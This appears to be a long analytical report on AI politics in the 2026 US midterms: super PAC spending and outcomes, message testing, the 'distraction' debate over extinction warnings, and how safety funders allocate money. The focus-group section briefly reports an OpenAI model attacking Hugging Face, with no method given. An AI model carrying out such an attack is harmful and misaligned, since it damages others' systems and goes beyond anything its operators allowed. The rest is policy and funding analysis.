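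Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces $125 million of its funding to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a $25 million donation under pressure from tech workers.

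Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, which wants binding safety rules, and Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. But Koltai found that the nonprofit passed about $24 million to three super PACs. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's gift helped the election effort, because one donor's restricted gift can free up another donor's money and this kind of nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors.

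Two smaller groups tried to make AI-industry money a liability for the candidates who benefited from it. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance with support from tech workers (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, attacked Republicans' records on AI.

Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, sorts the people involved in American AI politics into six groups:

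- The Tech Right thinks regulation protects established companies and helps China. It funds Leading the Future.
- AI Safety thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants both parties to take responsibility for preventing that. It funds Public First.
- AI Populists care most about who controls AI. They include Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.
- MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust the technology companies and have turned against data centres.
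- AI Ethics has influence on policy but spent nothing on candidates.
- Pragmatists help to write bills and stay out of campaigns.

The two populist factions disagree on most political issues, but both oppose data centres. Senator Josh Hawley's campaign against AI, which had divided Republicans by October, fits the MAGA Populist description well. Public First hoped to work with such Republicans. Guardrails Alliance showed some independence from its own side by spending against a Democratic congressman, Jimmy Gomez of California.

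### Why the totals differ

Published figures for election money linked to AI range from about $60 million to more than $500 million, mostly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts donations. Transformer's tracker counts what AI groups spend, based on filings with the Federal Election Commission (*About This Tracker*). Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) estimates the cost of campaign advertisements about technology. White, in *Tech Influence Watch*, warns against adding up what donors give, what committees raise and what committees spend, because these are the same dollars at three stages.

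| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $526.6 million | Contributions from crypto and AI companies and people linked to them | White |
| About $250 million | Spending by crypto and AI super PACs | White |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and leading donors to political groups, by September | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs, to 3 November | White |
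| $72.3 million | Spending by AI super PACs, to 6 November | Transformer |
| About $60 million | Ads about technology and AI in federal and governors' races | Tech Oversight |

White's total of $79 million, which she breaks down in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), is higher than Transformer's even though it is three days older, probably because each tracker keeps its own list of AI groups. You Can Push Back, for example, is funded by a crypto billionaire but spends mainly on AI regulation, so it could be counted under either industry. Neither total includes the more than $400 million that Elon Musk, who also owns an AI company, put into the midterms.

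Estimates of the AI money behind Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina, include $3.2 million, $4.1 million and $4.8 million. Some of the money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the super PAC's network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

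All these totals predate the committees' first post-election reports, which were due on 3 December. Groups already report late spending within 24 hours, so the new reports will probably add more information about donors than about the amount spent.

By Transformer's count, groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Transformer's earlier count, from April, had the industry ahead by $8.15 million to $3.56 million. Leading the Future still raised far more than its opponents but held much of the money back.

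### Which dangers did the ads mention?

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate who "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm praised a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First's two arms also changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience. None of these ads mentioned AI. Someone who voted for the Utah Democrat after seeing that ad was probably expressing a view of Trump, so such a victory is weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

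Candidates' own campaigns talked about technology more openly. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against big technology companies, found ads about technology in 136 races between July and the end of October, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The most common ads blamed technology companies and data centres for the cost of living or for corruption in Washington. In Alaska, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola said data centres were pushing up people's bills.

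Tech Oversight's search terms included "data center", "Big Tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", but none about extinction or superintelligence. Its count could therefore leave out an ad that warned only of human extinction and include one about a tax break for Meta that had nothing to do with AI.

In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) mention one ad that warned of extinction, which ran in Montana and featured Paul Christiano, the former government AI safety official who had publicly shared some of Jacob Coxon's concerns in September. They also report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy.

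Republicans campaigned on AI too. A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres, although Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as a hoax. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. An ad supporting Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas instead promoted AI and warned that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it for their own benefit.

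Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race for the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he called AI the most important issue of the election but tied it to jobs and affordability.

### Testing the message

Campaigners already had some evidence that extinction was a poor choice of message. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

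They used *maximum difference scaling*, which makes people choose between messages so that they can't rate everything as very important. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). A message picked as the most compelling 1,000 times and the least compelling 650 times would have a simple score of (1,000 − 650) ÷ 3,500, or +0.1.

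Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so the theme's score seems to depend least on exact wording. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. The paper's abstract says it did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

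The method only ranks messages against each other, so the theme in last place might still persuade some people. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about extinction. And people who find a message compelling may not act on it. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, which is a problem for a campaign that wants them to call their representative.

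Trippenbach and colleagues want to prevent catastrophe, but they suggest campaigning on jobs and children to get rules passed, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also reduce the larger dangers. This could work, but they admit that it could also stop at shallow measures such as parental controls for chatbots.

Their survey took place nine months before an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, and used dials to record their reactions to a script. The first script cited warnings from AI executives and failed to convince conservatives, so the firm replaced those warnings with an account of the attack. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. People who had considered catastrophe speculative now found it plausible.

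Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an argument that AI makes people dumber, so the attack may not explain the whole effect. Engagious did not name a sponsor or give a sample size in its summary. In the first round, people also supported six specific policies, including a "kill switch" and testing by the Department of Energy, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

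These findings are compatible with the survey. The script that worked began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the attack, and only then raised the possibility of catastrophe. Most campaign ads in 2026 covered only the first step, and a thirty-second ad has little time for the others.

### Forty votes against data centres

On the same day, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, nearly half of them in Ohio. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set conditions for companies that wanted tax breaks. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a lower count from Semafor of more than 30 localities in nine states. Semafor may have counted places instead of measures, or published before some results were in.

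The results were lopsided, but they came from places where opponents were organised enough to get a measure on the ballot, so they are not a representative sample of the country. Many of the measures passed in Ohio, a state Trump carried three times, which suggests that some of his supporters voted for them, though only results broken down by party could show how many.

These votes might affect the risk of extinction, even though none of them was about it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centre capacity. Companies need data centres to train larger models, so people worried about their electricity bills could slow AI more than any safety law has so far. However, the companies could build elsewhere instead, as the journalist Casey Newton argues in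 a column that Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises.

### Did the safety side win?

Hashim wrote the morning after the election that safety groups had "won big". The results below come mostly from Gage's guide and leave out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats. Some of the money went to primaries rather than the general election.

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
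|---|---|---|
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener | Won: Pete Ricketts. Lost: Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer |
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz. Lost: Jimmy Gomez | Lost: Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout, Jay Feely |

Five of the six Democrats won, but only one of the nine Republicans did. Five of Public First's nine candidates won, as did one of Leading the Future's six. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result better than their backer did. In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by the industry network, beat Singer, a Republican backed by the safety network.

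Democrats did well almost everywhere. They flipped more than 40 House seats, and Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, notes that they won a Senate race in Kansas for the first time since 1932. Newton lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first among the reasons. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres also helped. This is plausible, but its effect is very hard to isolate from national gains this large.

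The populist groups' record looks even better. Gage credits Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance with defeating all 11 of their targets, but this counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice. Nine of the ten people they targeted were Republicans. If each of the nine had an even chance of losing, all of them would lose only about once in 500 elections. If the national mood had already raised that chance to 85%, all nine would lose about 23% of the time, even if the ads had no effect. The true figure would be higher, because Republicans tend to do badly in the same years.

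Gomez's defeat is the only one that a swing against Republicans can't explain, because he was a Democrat who lost to a democratic socialist. It may have had more to do with his opponent's other policies than with AI.

Industry groups can also inflate their records by backing favourites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto's main super PAC network, whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed a 92% success rate. The network had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge calculated in late October that AI super PACs had put 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

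Gage and Hashim also disagree about how many competitive races Leading the Future lost, with Gage counting three and Hashim one. Gage's three include Buckhout's race, but White's election-night tally, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), lists Leading the Future's spending on her as primary spending, and she won the primary.

The safety side lost the race it spent the most on. In June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in New York City, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so it isn't clear what the industry gained.

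How much AI seemed to matter to voters depended on the question pollsters asked. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim and colleagues report that less than 0.5% of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue, and that 3% in a Reuters/Ipsos poll called AI the country's most important problem. These results are compatible, because a voter can have several major factors but only one top issue. The exit poll also combines AI with data centres, and it doesn't show how many people would otherwise have voted differently or whether any of them were thinking about extinction.

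A better test would compare the swing in targeted districts with the swing in similar districts where these groups spent nothing. That comparison would still be rough, because there were only ten targets and the groups chose races they thought they could win. Running the ads in randomly chosen areas would be more convincing, but few campaigns would agree to withhold ads from half their voters for research.

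The safety side may have won in another sense, since the next Congress will probably be friendlier to it. Hashim expects a bill requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved to pass early in 2027, although Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto. Politicians may also become less afraid of the industry's money, whatever caused the industry's losses. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

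Public First wanted allies in both parties, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Its new allies in Congress are therefore mainly Democrats, which could make AI safety look more like a Democratic cause.

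## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics argue that extinction warnings take attention, money and effort away from harms that AI already causes. They worry about this more in ministries, research conferences and company safety teams, where a few people decide which dangers to work on, than in election campaigns. In the 2026 campaign, candidates talked far more about electricity bills and jobs than about extinction.

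### The argument at its strongest

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, argues that AI executives point to a bigger danger instead of sowing doubt as the tobacco industry did. On this account, while politicians were negotiating the EU's AI Act in 2023, warnings that civilisation might end made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and implied that only AI's makers could control it. Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, mentions that there may have been a secret meeting but thinks the executives more likely just noticed that the story worked, so the argument does not require them to have invented the danger.

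Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, extends the argument to who decides what counts as a catastrophe. In leading AI developers' published safety frameworks, the usual triggers for action are help with weapons of mass destruction, skill at cyberattacks and loss of control. Most frameworks have no trigger for a model that discriminates against Black people in housing or hiring, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination. Silva argues that these frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and that the tests then shape which research gets funded and published. This can happen without anyone denying that discrimination exists, because it is treated as another department's responsibility.

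Silva draws on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were all of humanity. On this reading, people call a harm a catastrophe if it would affect him, but bias if it mostly affects Black people. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to divide their time while extinction is only a possibility.

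Luccioni and LaCroix add strained power grids, depleted water, exploited workers and invasive surveillance to the list of neglected harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' fears leave out poorer ones, and gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before chatbots arrived. It also reports that Britain's House of Lords thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers.

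### Four effects and four replies

Most people who make the distraction argument do so in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct it from newspapers, blogs and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
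2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Swoboda and colleagues question both. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.)

On hype and investment, they accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that warnings caused this, and they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted both the investors and the warnings. That is a judgement, and a reasonable one for 2023. It looks weaker over a longer period, since fear of unsafe AI was part of the reason Musk and Altman founded OpenAI.

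On whether the warnings gave executives more influence, Swoboda and colleagues point out that many academics and campaigners also signed the extinction statement, and that powerful industries have always dominated debates about their own regulation. The list of signatories is evidence of who signed, but it doesn't show whom ministers listened to afterwards. Rishi Sunak cited the developers' own warnings as a reason to act, which suggests that the warnings did increase the developers' influence.

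*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which they could not have used, offers better support for this reply. It studied 18 reports by committees that American states had set up to examine AI. None of the reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals against human interests. Yet of the 35 outsiders who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups. Companies can evidently dominate a policy debate without anyone mentioning extinction.

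Swoboda and colleagues' reply to the charge that companies steer discussion is their weakest. They cite two cases from 2024. Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff reporting safety risks. Google was responding to a scandal it could not ignore, so the case is little evidence of what companies prefer to discuss. The accusations against OpenAI are compatible with the charge, since a company could silence its staff about specific problems while its leaders talked freely about distant ones.

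The reply about laws has the most evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophic risks. These examples show that politicians can deal with both, but present harms might still have got more attention without the extinction warnings, since legislators spent months on SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it.

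Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one AI danger may spread to others. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think that useless.

Their reconstruction makes the distraction argument too easy to defeat because it requires all four effects, when one large effect would be enough to make a critic's case. It also omits Silva's point that company frameworks turn a narrow definition of danger into routine practice.

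### Are people less worried about present harms?

The argument contains at least three claims that researchers can test separately: that extinction warnings make the public worry less about present harms, that they reduce press coverage of those harms, and that they lead lawmakers to put less effort into addressing them. The evidence on the first claim is by far the best.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

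One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

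The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, so some results would look significant by chance. The adjusted p-value corrects for this, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
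| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing catastrophe, but mostly did not change their views of immediate harms. The exception was the May result for impact, which matched the distraction argument's prediction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Based on its unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large effect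 is unlikely but a small one is possible. The paper's title is a little firmer than its text, which says only that there is no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

The ratings are also a bit strange, because people rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as that of immediate risks. They probably did not take the question literally. This makes both the May result and its failure to reappear harder to interpret.

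People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. But each person read only a few headlines before answering, which is very different from months of coverage or a week like the one after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Hoes was careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

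### Did the press stop covering them?

The evidence on the press is much thinner. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI posed risks today. But in the largest count of news coverage, harm to society appeared in about seven times as many articles as existential risk. With so little coverage, existential risk could hardly have pushed other subjects out of the news for long, though it might have done so for short periods.

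Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search trends from 2023 in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. But searches measure public curiosity, not what editors chose to print. A direct test would compare the number of articles about discrimination or surveillance just before and after a burst of extinction coverage. September 2026 would suit this test because the timing of Coxon's post was unrelated to that of other AI stories.

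### Why lawmakers' time is different

Although survey respondents can rate every danger ten out of ten, legislatures have limited staff and time for hearings before an election break.

Suppose a committee holds 20 days of hearings a year and usually spends six of them on AI, all about present harms. After an extinction warning, it spends ten days on AI, five of them on extinction. Present harms then get one day less, even though AI gets more time overall. This could happen even if voters were as worried about discrimination as they were the year before. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction between individuals and institutions. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not show what happens to regulators' attention, expertise and funding.

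Researchers have counted which AI risks official documents mention, though nobody seems to have measured how much time lawmakers spend on each. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 US federal AI documents, both proposed and enacted, from January 2020 to January 2026. It looked for 24 kinds of risk, nine of which appear below. A document had "detailed measures" if it set out clear steps for dealing with a risk, typically in a paragraph or more.

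| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of those, with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
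| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Privacy and fraud, which are present harms, appear in many more of the documents than dangerous capabilities do, although critics could fairly point out that dangerous capabilities appear in more than discrimination does. The classic extinction scenario, in which a machine pursues its own goals, appears in under 6% of the documents. Environmental harm is just as neglected, so the extinction scenario is unlikely to be the reason. Hung and colleagues suggest that environmental and economic harms get little coverage because they raise questions of fairness on which people struggle to agree. If another topic has displaced these harms, national security is a more likely one, since 415 of the documents mention it.

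These counts are rough. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents, and MIT, whose researchers ran the project, warns that such models tend to count a document as covering a risk when it only uses governance language. The documents also exclude general laws, such as those against discrimination in lending, which may apply to AI without mentioning it. Because the counts combine all six years, they can't show whether attention to discrimination fell after 2023.

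The state committees' reports also focused more on present harms. Migineishvili and colleagues found that 61% of them discussed discrimination or toxic content and 44% discussed inequality and worse jobs, while only 11% mentioned dangerous capabilities. Most of these reports appeared in 2024 or 2025, after the extinction statement had made headlines around the world. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what members of 33 parliaments elsewhere said about AI's threats to work. The study covers only debates about work, so it doesn't measure how much time those parliaments gave to extinction, but it shows that they were still discussing jobs.

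The European case is harder to judge. According to Kayser-Bril, Ursula von der Leyen was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act a few months after she quoted the extinction statement. But the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, many of them aimed at present harms, only in 2026, when governments were worrying more about competitiveness than extinction. Concern about competitiveness seems to have weakened protections against both present harms and extinction.

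### Counting research papers

The clearest figures on competition between the two fields come from research conferences. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, based only on their titles and abstracts. The percentages below for the combined fields are calculated from Silva's counts.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
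| AI ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Ethics as a share of all papers | 5% | 6% |
| Ethics as a share of safety and ethics papers combined | 90% | 49% |

Ethics research grew, but safety research grew faster. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and their share of all papers in the field rose slightly. Safety's gain in share came from papers on neither subject, which fell from 95% of the total to 88%. But ethics fell from nine tenths of the research on AI's dangers to less than half, so a minister who asks for "the research on AI risk" will now get a very different mix of papers. These figures also cannot show how fast ethics would have grown if safety had not been competing for the same students.

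Most of the safety papers are not directly about extinction. Nearly three quarters concern how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers over the six years dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, AI deception, biological risks or tests for dangerous capabilities.

Silva has stronger evidence that safety researchers ignore certain harms than that they draw attention away from them. None of the safety papers named Black communities in its abstract. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definitions put most work on bias in language models under ethics. But in a separate vocabulary check that did not depend on those definitions, only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety. Some of the papers on race found that filters meant to remove toxic language treated speakers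 of African American English unfairly. Researchers published this work as ethics even though a safety measure had caused the harm.

### Could alarm about extinction help?

Extinction warnings could also make people more concerned about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That overstates the result, for the reasons above, but the idea in the title is plausible. A person who has just read that AI might kill everyone may become more suspicious of the software that screens job applications.

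The February experiment provides some support, because the catastrophe headlines made people think AI was *more* capable of immediate harm. The June estimates pointed in the same direction, but they were smaller and could easily be due to chance. None of these ratings shows whether alarm makes people want stricter rules on present harms. In May, Hoes and Gilardi did ask about support for AI policies, but their article focuses on how people perceived the risks.

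Warnings of extinction might also help efforts against present harms, because the two causes share some remedies and opponents. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that researchers in both fields want to understand opaque models and keep humans effectively in charge of them. An independent auditor whom a state hires because of catastrophic risk could also check for discrimination if the law required it. The 2025 attempt in Congress to override state AI laws threatened laws on both catastrophic risk and present harms, and child-safety campaigners helped defeat it. Some remedies conflict, however. Keeping a powerful model secret might protect it from terrorists but make it harder for outsiders to examine it for bias.

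Another view is that the choice between present harms and extinction is partly false. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use Toby Ord's idea of a *risk factor*, something that may not destroy humanity on its own but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

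The paper argues that AI can act in this way without becoming superintelligent, by changing who holds power and by making information less secure. Rivalry over AI between the United States and China, for instance, could increase the chance of war and divert resources from other dangers. Surveillance gives governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them, which could help a tyranny last. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of these possibilities is.

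If they are right, some work on present harms also helps prevent extinction, which gives safety researchers a reason to care about surveillance and disinformation. Those researchers would have much less reason to care about a program that unfairly rejects Black applicants for mortgages. It is hard to see how such a program could lead to extinction, so people who rank harms by their contribution to extinction would still put it near the bottom.

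## How do funders and government institutes rank AI risks?

Some major funders rank AI's harms by how much they contribute to the risk of extinction. These funders and the governments that run AI testing institutes seldom publish a ranking, so their priorities are easier to see in what they fund.

### Who pays, and for what?

The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to AI safety of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

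These totals show money promised, which grantees may take years to spend. They cover technical research, security and *fieldbuilding*, which means training people and starting organisations. Biosecurity has its own total and policy work isn't listed, so the funder's full spending on AI risk is probably higher.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much smaller. It advises Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts that year's recommendations at $34.33 million, including about $9.7 million that Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), based on sorting the 89 recipients by hand, estimates that $29 million of the total went to AI. The fund has grown a lot, but not steadily. The round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*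 add up to $5.4 million for 2020, $42 million for 2023 and $24 million for 2024.

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants, also covers other donors. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information. The table uses the two funders' own numbers where they exist.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
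| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly other people's donations that it directs; the 2026 figure doubles the first half-year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million | Recommendations for all causes, mostly AI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Planned donations, possibly including other causes |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Grants for safety research |
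| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A guess at the AI safety share of a $1 billion programme |

By these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the roughly half a billion dollars that the bulletin's funders gave in 2025. Researchers it turns down can apply elsewhere, but most of the other donors are far smaller.

AI companies also pay for safety research, mostly their own, but don't publish comparable totals. In July 2023 OpenAI made one of the few public commitments, promising a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team never received anything close to that amount.

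Money for AI ethics is harder to count, because much of it reaches universities and civil rights groups through general budgets. The closest comparison is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that promised $500 million over five years in October 2025. That is $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, and it also covers the arts and education. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) noted that some people worried about alignment disputed that their side had more resources, a position that would now be hard to defend for private donations.

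Both sums are tiny beside the cost of building AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mainly data centres and chips, which is about 800 times what the safety donors gave. (Data centres cost more than researchers do, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many people work on each.)

### Safety money and AI shares

Much of the expected new funding for AI safety depends on the success of the companies that safety researchers worry about. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since completed its listing. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund,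 and those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. Its founders have also promised to give away 80% of their equity.

Only some of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic says it will keep its safety research inside the company and suggests AI's effects on jobs as one use for the new fund. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) promises at least $1 billion over a year, but its list of uses for the money begins with curing diseases. The foundation's programme on "AI resilience", which includes model safety, is run by one of OpenAI's founders.

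In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth invested in AI. He asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One replied that Claude's estimate was 10% and that they would have guessed higher.

Donors who own AI shares and fund efforts to restrain AI are acting against their own financial interest, which is some evidence that they are sincere. Their grantees might still hesitate to campaign for something that would ruin the donor. Tallinn, at least, does not discourage them from seeking strict limits, since the bulletin lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among his priorities.

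### From a donor's criteria to a researcher's career

Open Philanthropy said for years that it chose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. A problem is important if it affects many people a great deal, neglected if it receives little other funding, and tractable if money can help solve it. Extinction ranks high on importance almost by definition. In 2015 it also ranked high on neglectedness, since hardly anyone was funding work on it.

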